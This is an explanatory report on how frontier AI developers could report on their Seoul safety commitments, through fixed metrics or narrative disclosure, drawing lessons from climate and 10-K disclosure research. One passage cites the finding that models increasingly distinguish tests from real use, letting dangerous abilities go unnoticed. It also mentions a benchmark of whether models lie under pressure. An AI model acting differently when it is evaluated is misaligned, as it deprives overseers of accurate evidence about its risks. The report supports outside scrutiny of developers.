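# Fixed metrics or narrative disclosure for frontier AI safety commitments

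## What AI developers promise about safety, and two ways to report on it

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Since 2023, several have publicly promised to test their models for severe dangers, such as help with building biological weapons, to apply safeguards against those dangers, and to report on the tests and safeguards. Most of these promises were voluntary, but California and the European Union have since turned parts of them into law.

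People outside a company can rarely watch it keep a safety promise, so they depend on what it reports. The company can publish figures that every developer calculates the same way, or explain its own practice in its own words. Companies have reported on climate and sustainability in both ways since long before AI developers existed, with mixed results. In either field, a report is useful if it helps outsiders distinguish companies that keep their commitments from those that don't.

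### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Mistral in France, Naver in South Korea and Zhipu in China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI signed later, as the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported the following February, bringing the total to 20.

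*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, has eight paragraphs. The first five deal with managing risk. Signatories promise to assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduce it. They also promise to explain how they will choose safeguards that keep the risk below those thresholds, to set out in advance what they will do if a model reaches one, and to keep improving how they do all of this. In the sixth paragraph, they commit to assigning people and money to this work. In the last two, they commit to publishing how they are carrying out the other commitments and explaining what part outsiders play in checking this.

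Under the most demanding clause, which applies "in the extreme", a company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an outside rating by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

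The commitments allow a company to withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit, though the company should still share the details with trusted bodies such as its home government. They also allow a company to change its approach as the science develops, if it publicly explains why. A closing note adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but the signatories did not specify who would make that assessment or what kind of report it would be based on.

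They did agree that each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, twelve had done so by the end of that year: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Of the other eight, according to METR's companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, and 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, still used the total of twelve in September 2026.

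Of the 20 signatories, 12 have published the document they promised, which is the part of the promise that is easiest to check. Anyone can verify that count, but it doesn't show whether the documents are any good.

### The parts of a safety framework

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do about them. The names vary (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework), but the same parts appear across frameworks. METR's counts, based on the versions in force in December 2025, show how far the twelve frameworks agree.

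| Part | What the developer writes down | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The severe harms it will watch for, most often biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research | 12 |
| Capability threshold | The level of model ability that calls for a stronger response | 9 |
| Test | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| | How it will draw out everything the model can do | 7 |
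| Safeguard | Limits on use of the released model | 12 |
| | Protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) against theft | 11 |
| | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Governance | Who oversees all this, and how the policy changes | 12 |

OpenAI's treatment of biological weapons shows how the parts connect. The risk is that a model helps someone make a weapon they could not have made otherwise. A model reaches the threshold OpenAI calls "High" if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools they had in 2021. OpenAI derives its thresholds from threat models, or accounts of how harm would come about, which an internal safety advisory group approves. Staff test the model against the threshold, and they have to try hard to draw out its abilities, since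 a weak test could make a dangerous model look harmless. If the model reaches High, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses the term if-then commitment for promises like this, which commit a company to a particular response if a model has a particular capability.

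Much depends on how "meaningful" and "sufficiently" are interpreted. Aviation and nuclear power manage risk with explicit numbers, but Bengio and colleagues found that frontier safety frameworks "typically do not use explicit quantitative risk thresholds". Such a threshold would state how much harm, at what probability, the company is prepared to accept. A capability threshold describes an ability, so somebody still has to judge how much harm would follow from it. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) found that developers often don't state this judgement or their reasons for choosing one threshold over another. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern but would need a quantity to be enforced consistently.

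A few developers did commit to numbers. METR singled out xAI and Magic for relying on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a score. One of xAI's conditions for deploying a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. This rate measures behaviour in a test and does not estimate harm. Zhu, who compared successive versions of the frameworks, found that xAI replaced the MASK limit with a qualitative criterion in June 2026. Google DeepMind had earlier deleted "2x", its example of how much AI would have to speed up AI development to count as a danger.

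### One promise in three forms

Suppose a developer has promised that outside experts test each model before release. Real companies have made similar promises. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to open their systems to testing before deployment. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

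The invented company released four models last year. Outside testers had three weeks with the first and three days each with the second and third. The version of the third they tested was older than the one that went on sale. Nobody outside the company tested the fourth, which the company regarded as a minor update.

A fixed metric is an indicator with one definition, unit and scope, which every company reports alike every year. For this promise it could look like this:

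> Models released: 4. Models that an outside organisation tested before release: 3. Share: 75%.

A reader can compare the 75% with a competitor's 100% or last year's 50%, but can't tell from it that two of the three tests lasted three days. The company could also reach 100% cheaply by buying a one-day test of every minor update. Improving a reported number without a matching improvement in what it is meant to measure is called metric gaming. The percentage depends heavily on whoever writes the definition, who decides whether a minor update counts as a model, whether a paid contractor counts as outside, and how long a test has to last.

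Narrative disclosure is a written account in which the company chooses what to say about its risks, practices and reasons:

> We believe that external scrutiny is essential to responsible development. This year we deepened our work with leading independent experts, whose insights informed our release decisions.

All of that might be true, but it would be just as true of a company that had shown one model to one professor. Text so general that it fits most companies, or the same company in any year, is called boilerplate. Vague or selective statements that make a company's environmental conduct look better than it is are usually called greenwashing. But a company that is free to choose what it reports can also include details that no percentage would convey. A franker company could explain that testers had coaxed dangerous instructions out of the third model, that engineers had fixed the fault,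 and that nobody had repeated the test afterwards.

Structured narrative sits between the two. The company writes freely, but in answer to a list of questions that all companies get:

> Which of this year's models did outside organisations test before release, and for how long? Did they test the version you released? What did they find, and what did you change as a result?

Now the company has to mention the fourth model, leave a conspicuous gap, or lie.

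A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) shows what free text can add to a fixed answer. It asked developers whether the released version of their flagship model was the one that had gone through the final round of safety tests, and offered three answers. Zhipu, xAI and OpenAI all chose "Yes", but OpenAI added that it had run its evaluations on an earlier checkpoint (a saved state of the model in training) and then confirmed the automated results on the final one. The remark makes OpenAI look either a little less careful than the others or a little more candid about something they all do, and the survey doesn't give enough information to tell which.

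### What a report can describe

A company can report four kinds of information about a safety promise, each as a figure or in prose. For outside testing, it can report the resources it spent, such as the fees it paid to testers. It can report the procedure it followed, such as giving testers access before release and having an executive read their findings. It can report the results, such as how often testers got the model to give dangerous help. Finally, it can report the harm that people did with the model once it was on sale.

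Spending is the easiest to count but the furthest from what the public cares about, since a company can spend heavily on bad tests. Procedures are almost as easy to confirm. Results come closer to what the public cares about, but they depend on the testers' skill and access. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no dangers is poor evidence that there are none, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed. Harm is what the public cares about, but a report of a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it.

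One partial remedy is to record near misses. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers report incidents, including harms that almost happened, to governments, other developers and independent experts. They noted that the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harm from systems already in use. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

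### Five tests of a reporting design

Any proposal for how developers should report, in figures or in words, can face the same five questions.

1. Does it separate good practice from bad?
2. Does it permit comparison between companies, and between years?
3. Is it costly to fake?
4. Will it survive technical change?
5. Can anybody act on it?

The first question can be made precise by dividing the probability that a developer that keeps its promise would publish a given report by the probability that one that breaks its promise would publish the same report. If 95% of keepers and 90% of breakers would publish the boilerplate above, the ratio is 1.06, and a reader who thought it 50% likely that the developer had kept its promise should now think it 51% likely. If 90% of keepers but only 30% of breakers would publish some other statement, the ratio is 3, and the reader's estimate rises from 50%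 to 75%. These percentages are made up, but they show that a report can be accurate, detailed and well written and still have a ratio close to 1. The promise itself can also be the problem, since *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) concludes that many commitments are too vague for anyone to determine whether the company has kept them.

Comparability is the degree to which a difference between two reports reflects a difference in practice rather than in definition or scope. Current thresholds are hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares two developers' thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's High threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm to expect. The same model could therefore cross the first and not the second, so if only one company announced a breach,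 a reader could not tell from that which had the more dangerous model. A scorecard, an outsider's rating of companies against a list of indicators, has the same problem if it relies on such reports.

The same paper points out that developers often rely on internal, proprietary tests, so outsiders cannot verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Other fields usually address this problem with assurance, in which an independent party checks a company's report, as an auditor checks its accounts. Assurance makes it riskier for a company to publish false statements, but does little about true statements that are uninformative.

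The fourth question is in tension with the second, because comparison over time needs stable definitions and AI keeps changing. Once every new model gets nearly full marks on a benchmark, for example, its scores no longer distinguish between models. Developers therefore have legitimate reasons to revise their commitments, but the freedom to revise also lets them quietly weaken one. Readers need to see the material changes, meaning those important enough that they have to be reported. A silent change is a material change to a published commitment that the company's own account of the revision does not identify.

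As for the fifth, a regulator, customer or investor needs to know what would follow from a bad report. "Nobody outside the company tested the fourth model" suggests an obvious next step, unlike "Our safety culture continues to mature."

### How far the climate comparison goes

Sustainability reporting is a useful comparison because in both fields the company knows far more than anyone outside it, and much of the harm falls on people who have no say in the company. Kolt and colleagues describe an "information deficit between industry and government" in AI, a description that would also fit a chemical plant. Both fields began with voluntary pledges, and legal duties followed. Climate reporting has a longer history, so researchers have had time to study how companies respond when asked for narrative disclosures or fixed metrics.

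The comparison breaks down over units. Greenhouse gas emissions come in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and a tonne from one chimney can stand beside a tonne from another. Catastrophic AI risk has no such unit, though there have been attempts to construct one. Anterola and colleagues use expected harm. For each route by which an attacker might use a model, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

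They then subtract what the harm would have been without AI. For cyberattacks, they could start from an estimate of worldwide damage, about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Most of the other inputs are their own assumptions, offered as illustration, so the unit has hardly any measurements behind it. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number.

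There is no record of outcomes either. An inspector can check a power station's reported emissions against the fuel it burned, but the absence of a catastrophe proves very little about how safe an AI developer is. A developer whose conduct carries a 1% chance of disaster each year would get through ten years without one about 90% of the time. With a 0.1% chance each year, it would do so about 99% of the time. By the arithmetic of the first test, that is a ratio of only 1.1 for a tenfold difference in danger. So if emissions figures work well, that is only weak evidence that figures would work for the dangerousness of a model. It is better evidence that they would work for things one can count and check, such as whether an outside test took place.

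The last difference is the number of companies. Thousands report on climate, while the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI concerns what the European Commission calls a "small number of providers", and only twelve developers have a framework to report on. Statistical studies that need thousands of companies aren't possible here. But one person can read twelve frameworks in full, which nobody can do with thousands of annual reports, so part of the case for reducing everything to figures no longer applies. The developers also watch each other closely. Anterola and colleagues argue that if one adopts a weaker or less checkable threshold, the others come under pressure to match it.

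## Climate risk described in words: company annual reports

In 2017 the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), set up by an international body of financial regulators, recommended 11 items for companies to disclose to investors about climate change. The items fall into four categories. A company describes who oversees climate risk (governance), how staff identify and handle it (risk management), and how climate change could affect the business (strategy). It also gives figures for its exposure and goals (metrics and targets). Most of the items are descriptions, and the company decides what to put in them.

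Companies could announce their support for the recommendations regardless of what they later disclosed. More than 2,000 companies and associations had announced support by the time Bingler, Kraus and Leippold wrote about the recommendations. FM magazine's *Engagement, consistency key to bridging climate reporting gaps* cites a progress report that found only 4% of organisations disclosed all 11 recommended items, and around 40% disclosed at least five.

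### What the supporters wrote

In *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (2022), Bingler, Kraus, Leippold and Webersinke asked whether companies disclosed more after they began supporting the TCFD. They built a language model, ClimateBERT, to find text on climate risk and sort it into the four categories. They trained it on more than 17,000 hand-labelled sentences about climate risk and 300,000 ordinary sentences from annual reports. They then ran it on six years of annual reports from more than 800 supporters, including years before 2017 as a baseline.

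Between 2017 and 2020, the amount of climate-risk information in the reports rose by only about 1.9 percentage points. Most of the increase came under governance and risk management, where a company can describe its committees and procedures without revealing how exposed it is. Outside energy and utilities, companies wrote very little under strategy or metrics and targets. Bingler and colleagues concluded that supporters might have just rearranged what they already published, and that their support was mostly cheap talk, meaning statements a company can make without giving anything up.

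The task force's own assessment had shown a rise of 6 points, but it judged only whether a company had covered an item, while ClimateBERT measured how much the company had written. The two methods can even disagree about which topics companies neglect. In the figures FM magazine gives, strategy is the best-covered category and governance the worst, nearly the reverse of the ClimateBERT result. Differences between the samples may explain some of the gap. Still, anyone grading prose first has to decide whether one sentence on a topic counts as covering it.

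### Vague commitments and emissions

The second study looked at commitments. In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions* (2024), the same four researchers used a newer version of ClimateBERT, which they had trained further on about two million paragraphs of climate-related news, research abstracts and company reports. It picked out climate commitments and judged whether each was specific, which meant numerical and quantifiable. The score for a report was:

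cheap talk index = non-specific climate commitments ÷ all climate commitments

A report with ten commitments, six of them vague, scores 0.6. A company that makes one vague promise scores 1, a worse score than that of a company that makes fifty promises and gives figures for half of them. The index measures only wording, so a precise promise counts as specific even if the company never keeps it.

Bingler and colleagues studied 14,584 annual reports for 2010 to 2020 from the roughly 1,500 large companies in the MSCI World share index. They found that climate commitments grew by nearly 20% over the decade, while cheap talk grew by almost 80%. Among banks and other financial companies, commitments grew by over 150% and cheap talk by more than 60%.

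Public pledges weren't associated with more specific writing. In slides presented before publication, Bingler and colleagues compared companies within the same sector and year. TCFD supporters scored 3 to 4 points higher on the index (out of 100) than other companies in two of their models, and about 8 points higher in a third. For 2017 to 2020 alone, the gap in the first two models shrank to between 2 and 3 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Companies with an emissions target approved by the Science Based Targets initiative wrote no more specifically than the rest. The only group that did clearly better, scoring 4 to 6 points lower, was the companies targeted by Climate Action 100+, an alliance of investors that presses large emitters to act. Investors chose those companies, so the pressure may not explain the whole difference, but this was the only one of the three groups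 in which people outside the company were asking follow-up questions.

The link with emissions is weaker than the summary "cheap talkers increase emissions more" suggests. The slides show no association over the full period from 2010 to 2020. From 2017 to 2020, companies with a higher index did have faster growth in total emissions, which include those of their suppliers and customers. For emissions from companies' own operations and the energy they bought, the association appeared in one model but not in another. The equation also pairs each year's index with that year's change in emissions, so it can't show that vague wording predicts later emissions.

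Other researchers have used different texts to test the connection between what companies say and what they do, and their results conflict. Coen, Herman and Pegram (2022) compared 725 sustainability reports with ten years of emissions changes and found that the connection depended on the type of talk. ECGI, a research network on corporate governance, summarises research which found that banks that stress the environment heavily in their reports lend no more to green companies than other banks do, and are more likely to lend to polluting ones.

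*Do firms walk the climate talk?* (Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence on the other side. It studies earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors and analysts. Across 4,921 companies from 2002 to 2024, those whose managers talked about climate more than the company's characteristics would predict went on to cut carbon dioxide emissions. Unlike the same-year comparison, this result shows that talk predicted later cuts. The findings may differ because analysts on a call can ask managers what they mean, though the study doesn't establish this.

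### Thirty years of American risk sections

Researchers have a much longer record of companies describing ordinary business risk in prose. American listed companies file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. Since 2005, the 10-K has had to include a section describing the company's most significant risks in words.

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, analysed filings from 10,452 companies between 1996 and 2013. They counted a sentence as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that at least 75% of companies used that year. Over the period, the median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000, and the amount of boilerplate tripled. Three topics, including risk factors, accounted for virtually all the added length, and each followed a new disclosure rule.

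The passages on risk contained remarkably little information that a reader could look up:

| Per 1,000 words | Risk factors | Everything outside the compliance topics |
|---|---|---|
| Specific names, places, dates and amounts | 14 | 54 |
| Informative numbers | 1.3 | 19 |

The 2005 rule shows how this came about. Before it, companies with volatile share prices wrote a lot about risk and stable companies wrote little, so readers could learn something from length alone. Afterwards, stable companies also wrote long risk sections, which were more generic and repetitive than those of volatile companies. In likelihood-ratio terms, the rule made safe and risky companies more likely to publish the same thing. Dyer and colleagues also checked 16,038 annual reports from companies outside the United States, where the rule didn't apply, and found almost no text of this kind and no increase.

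Shared wording isn't always evasion, however. The boilerplate score was highest, at 87%, in statements on internal financial controls, where the rules prescribe much of the content. Dyer and colleagues did not test whether the text they counted was useful to anyone, and Miller (2017), in *Discussion of “the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure”*, advised caution about drawing strong conclusions from any one of their findings.

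### When investors can learn from prose

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, tested the usefulness of risk disclosures. They had a program count the names of people, places and organisations, together with percentages, sums of money, times and dates, and divided the total by the length of the risk section. "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier" scores zero, but identifying the segment as China and the supplier as Microsoft would raise the score. Accounting students who rated a sample by hand broadly agreed with the program (the correlation was 0.51).

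Across 14,865 reports filed from 2006 to 2011, share prices moved more in the three days around filing when the risk section was more specific. An increase in specificity of one standard deviation went with only 0.08 percentage points of extra movement, compared with an average movement of 4%. The effect came mostly from figures, especially sums of money and dates, while names alone had no clear effect. Companies that wrote more specifically might simply have been ones whose shares always moved more, but Hope and colleagues found that the 2006 specificity scores did not explain price movements from 2001 to 2004, before the section was compulsory.

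A price movement shows only that investors reacted. A second test more directly measures whether the text helped people judge risk accurately. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley publish an optimistic, a central and a pessimistic value for each share. If they understand a company's risks, shares with a wider range of values should tend to have a larger gap between the central value and the actual price a year later. In 627 cases, this held for companies with the most specific risk sections but not for those with the least specific.

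These results may not carry over to frontier AI developers, which spend heavily on research. Companies that spent more on research wrote less specifically, presumably to keep secrets from competitors, and the market effect appeared only among companies that reported no research spending.

Even repetitive text can carry information when it changes. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018), in *Lazy Prices*, compared each American company's filings from 1995 to 2014 with its own filings from the year before. Their leading example is Baxter, a maker of medical products whose reports had barely changed for years. In the report it filed in February 2010, mentions of "recall" rose by 50% and mentions of its Colleague infusion pump by 182%. Baxter also reworded a warning about possible further charges to include "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price didn't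 react. About two months later, the *New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening the rules on such pumps, and then that Baxter had to recall its own. The shares lost more than 20% in two weeks.

The pattern held generally. An investor who bought the companies whose text had changed least, and bet against those whose text had changed most, would have earned an extra 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month. Using changes in the risk section alone, the investor would have earned an extra 1.88 points a month, although that section was compulsory for only about half the period. About 86% of the changes were negative in tone, and changes also predicted bankruptcies and lower profits.

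So the information was public, and investors missed it. Cohen and colleagues point out that financial tables print last year's figures next to this year's, but nobody does the same for the text. They also cite a count showing that people download the average annual report from the SEC's website 28 times immediately after filing. The SEC's remedy for risk sections longer than 15 pages, according to the American Accounting Association's *Do Risk Summaries Actually Help Investors Understand Financial Risks?*, is a two-page summary. A summary is quicker to read, but it doesn't mark what is new. Anyone can likewise compare the text of successive versions of an AI developer's safety framework.

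### Why companies write boilerplate

Many companies avoid specific text, even if it is more useful to investors, largely for legal reasons. Shareholders can sue a company for leaving out a foreseeable problem, which gives it a strong reason to mention everything (Harvard Magazine, 2019). Lori Zyskowski, a partner at the law firm Gibson Dunn, told FEI Daily that fear of such lawsuits largely drives what companies write about risk. Compulsory risk disclosures do seem to shield companies from litigation, according to research by Allen Huang and Amy Zang described by HKUST (2022).

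A company can mention every risk without being vague, but it has little to lose by being vague. Cazier, McMullin and Treu, whose work Mondaq summarises, studied court decisions from 2005 to 2015 and letters from SEC reviewers. Both courts and reviewers were less likely to find fault with standardised risk language, and the SEC very rarely asked a company to remove a generic risk. Reviewers do sometimes object, and Hope and colleagues describe one who told Eagle Materials, a building materials supplier, that one of its warnings was "too broad and generic". But a company that expects no such letter has good reason to prefer wording that has already held up in court to new wording that might turn out to be wrong.

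That preference also encourages copying, from last year's report and from other companies. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), which used language models to code the climate reporting of 828 American companies, treats imitation as one of the main things that undermine the reporting's value. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why We Need Mutual Fund Boilerplate* reports that about 80% of the text on strategy and risk in more than 23,000 investment fund filings came from the previous year, and defends the practice. The Baxter case gives some support to that view, since a new warning is easier to find in a report that otherwise stays the same, but copying from competitors doesn't have this advantage.

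### From a vague sentence to a checkable one

An invented chain of shops might write this about climate change:

> Extreme weather could disrupt our operations and adversely affect our results.

No event could prove the sentence wrong. It is true if a flood destroys half the company's stock and equally true if it never rains again. The company could instead write:

> Three of our 14 warehouses, which together hold 40% of our stock, are in areas where the Environment Agency's flood map shows a yearly flood risk of 1% or more. We will empty the most exposed one, in Carlisle, by 30 June 2027.

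Anyone with the 14 addresses can look them up on the map, which the company doesn't control. On 1 July 2027, a journalist can go to Carlisle and see whether the warehouse is empty. But an auditor has to check the 40%, because only the company's records show where its stock is. The sentence is checkable because each claim in it could turn out to be false, and the reader knows where and when to look.

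A count of names and numbers measures this only roughly. The sentence "We opened our first shop in Carlisle in 1931" would also score well, and companies would write more sentences like it if regulators graded them on such a count. In their slides, Bingler and colleagues cite research showing that companies already adjust their wording to suit the software that reads it.

The better sentence also doesn't make the company comparable with its competitors. A competitor might use a different map or count only floods that reach the loading bay, and neither company has to mention a supplier whose only factory is beside the same river. To compare them, a reader would need both to answer the same question about the same kinds of sites.

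## Compulsory figures on emissions and mine safety

Some governments have required companies to publish a particular number, whatever else they choose to write. If publishing it changes conduct, these companies should start behaving differently from similar companies that don't have to publish it. Researchers have tested this with a British and an American rule on greenhouse gas emissions and an American rule on mine safety. All three rules required companies only to report, not to pollute less or run safer mines.

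### Difference-in-differences

Suppose emissions from British companies fall by 17% after a reporting rule comes in. Part of that fall might have happened anyway, because of fuel prices or a recession. To remove that part, researchers look at how emissions changed over the same years in a comparison group that the rule didn't cover. The method is called difference-in-differences. Here is an invented example, in thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide:

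| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| British companies (covered) | 1,000 | 828 | −17.2% |
| Companies elsewhere (not covered) | 600 | 540 | −10% |

If British emissions had followed the others, they would have fallen by 10%, to 900. They actually fell to 828, which is 8% lower, so the estimated effect of the rule is an 8% cut. The British companies emit more in both periods, but this doesn't affect the estimate because the method compares changes and not levels.

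Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, wrote the same comparison as an equation:

ln(emissions) = α₀ + α₁ × Post + α₂ × (Post × Treat) + controls + fixed effects

Post is 1 in the years after the rule and 0 before it. Treat is 1 for companies the rule covers and 0 for the rest. The fixed effects absorb lasting differences between companies, such as size, and shocks that affect every company in a given year. α₂ then measures the extra change among the covered companies. In the example, it is ln(0.828) − ln(0.9), or about −0.083, which converts to a cut of 8%.

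The method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same proportion without the rule. That assumption fails if something else, such as a new tax, affects only one group at about the same time. The estimate is also wrong if the rule changes the comparison group's behaviour.

### The British duty to report emissions

From autumn 2013, UK law required British companies listed on major stock exchanges to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. They had to report the tonnes emitted by their own operations (Scope 1), the tonnes from the electricity, heat, steam and cooling they bought (Scope 2), and a ratio of emissions to some measure of activity, such as sales.

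Downar and colleagues compared these companies with listed companies based in other western European countries from 2009 to 2018. Large industrial plants in Europe already had to report their emissions to the EU's carbon market, and an independent verifier checked each report. The researchers traced every plant to its owner and added up each company's emissions from these reports, so a company couldn't produce an apparent cut by changing how it calculated the figure in its annual report.

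Emissions from the British companies fell by about 8% relative to the others. Emissions per unit of sales fell by about 10%, and profit margins didn't change significantly. Companies with fewer plants, in fewer countries and sectors, tended to cut more.

The size of the effect is surprising because the rule revealed very little new information. The plant figures were already in a public register, and more than two-thirds of the British companies had been reporting voluntarily to the Carbon Disclosure Project, which collects environmental data from companies. The rule made each company add up its plants' emissions and print the total in a document sent to its shareholders, a requirement that Downar and colleagues compare to a pillory.

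The main doubt is whether other policy changes caused some of the cut in emissions. The EU carbon market entered a new phase in 2013, British power producers faced an extra charge on emissions during the period, and the same British law introduced other reporting duties on the environment, diversity and human rights. Downar and colleagues believe the carbon market changes affected both groups alike, but they can't rule out that the wider environmental reporting duties contributed to the cut.

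They also measured only Scope 1 emissions from plants in Europe. A factory that shuts its own generator and buys electricity instead will lower its Scope 1 figure, even if the power station it buys from is just as dirty. Tan, Luo and Su compared countries and found that reporting mandates also reduced emissions among companies' suppliers and customers, which suggests that companies aren't generally just moving emissions elsewhere.

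*Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019), another study of the British law, estimated the cut at about 16%. It relied on figures that companies had volunteered and on estimates by data providers, so the 8% figure is based on better measurements. But because one estimate is twice the other, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

### The American programme, plant by plant

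The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), applies to individual plants. In most industries, a plant has to report if it emits at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. More than 6,200 plants reported for 2010, and together they accounted for roughly half of American emissions. Many reports include figures for individual boilers or furnaces.

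Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared American plants with Canadian ones, which had already been publishing their emissions for years. After the EPA first published the American data in January 2012, emissions from American plants fell 7.9% relative to Canadian plants. The cuts were concentrated in industries that can't easily move abroad, such as cement, so offshoring is an unlikely explanation.

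Plants began measuring their emissions in 2010 and reporting them privately to EPA, two years before the public saw any figures. Tomar estimated their 2008 and 2009 emissions and found no significant fall when private reporting began. Emissions fell only after publication. Reporting to the regulator alone was apparently not enough to reduce emissions in the American programme, which matters for AI because the Seoul commitments let developers keep some details from the public and share them only with trusted bodies such as governments.

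Tomar's explanation is that managers used the published data to benchmark their plants against similar ones. Plants that emitted more for their output than their peers went on to make larger cuts. This relationship appeared only in data that managers could have seen at the time, not in more recent figures that EPA hadn't yet published. Plants also cut more if their owners regularly looked up competitors' financial reports. Differences in emissions within industries shrank by 20% to 31%.

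The prospect of regulation seems to have given managers a reason to act on the comparison, since the cuts were larger in states whose senators favoured climate legislation. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public.

Tomar's main estimate covers only 2010 to 2013 and assumes that Canada is a good guide to what would have happened in the United States without the programme. Fracking had made natural gas more plentiful in the United States, which could have led plants to switch from dirtier fuels, though Tomar adjusts for regional gas prices. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues studied the same programme at the company level and found a less encouraging result: covered companies reduced their emissions relative to business size more than other companies did, but not their total emissions.

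### Power plants and the 25,000-tonne threshold

Tomar left out power plants because they already faced detailed reporting requirements and heavy climate regulation. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) studied these plants in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*. The government had long published emissions data for power plants of all sizes, though in a form that was harder to use. So Yang and colleagues could compare plants above the reporting threshold with smaller ones from 2004 to 2018, using actual records from before and after the programme began.

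Plants in the programme cut their carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt-hour of electricity by 7% relative to plants outside it. The reduction was 10% at plants owned by publicly traded companies, which Yang and colleagues think is consistent with pressure from shareholders. That differs from Tomar's finding, but the two studies cover different industries, and for power plants the programme mainly made existing data easier to find.

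Some companies owned plants on both sides of the threshold. Their emission rates fell at the large plants, which had to report, and rose by 25% to 56% at the small plants, which didn't.

Whether this cancels out the benefit depends on the mix of plants. A hypothetical company might have one large plant emitting 1 million tonnes a year and one small plant emitting 15,000. If each plant keeps generating the same amount of electricity, a 7% cut at the large plant saves 70,000 tonnes, while a 56% rise at the small one adds only 8,400. But if the large plant emits 100,000 tonnes and the company has three plants of the small size, the cut saves 7,000 tonnes and a 25% rise at the small plants adds 11,250. The company's published figures would improve in both cases.

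The shift also makes the 7% harder to interpret, since the small plants are the comparison group. If large plants cut their emission rate by 3% and small plants raised theirs by 4%, the estimated effect would be almost 7%, more than twice the real improvement at the large plants. The other serious doubt is that other climate policies may have put more pressure on large power plants than on small ones, a concern that led Tomar to exclude the industry.

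### An uncertain future for the American data

The programme is still law, but the government wants to end most of it. In September 2025 the agency that runs it proposed to stop collecting data from almost every industry (EPA, 2025). Local gas distributors would never have to report again, and the rest of the oil and gas industry would not have to report until 2034. In February 2026, EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* postponed the deadline for 2025 data from 31 March to 30 October and deferred the rest of the proposal, which was still pending in August 2026. Meanwhile, some states are expanding their own reporting rules, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

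Many oil and gas companies have publicly asked EPA to keep the programme. *Inside the struggle to dismantle America's greenhouse gas data* (Santarsiero and Braun, 2026) reports that the industry has also lobbied privately to weaken a revised method for counting methane. One consultant predicted that the new method could raise some companies' reported methane emissions by four to ten times. The companies would not have leaked more gas, so a reader comparing years would need to know that the method had changed.

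### Mine safety records in financial reports

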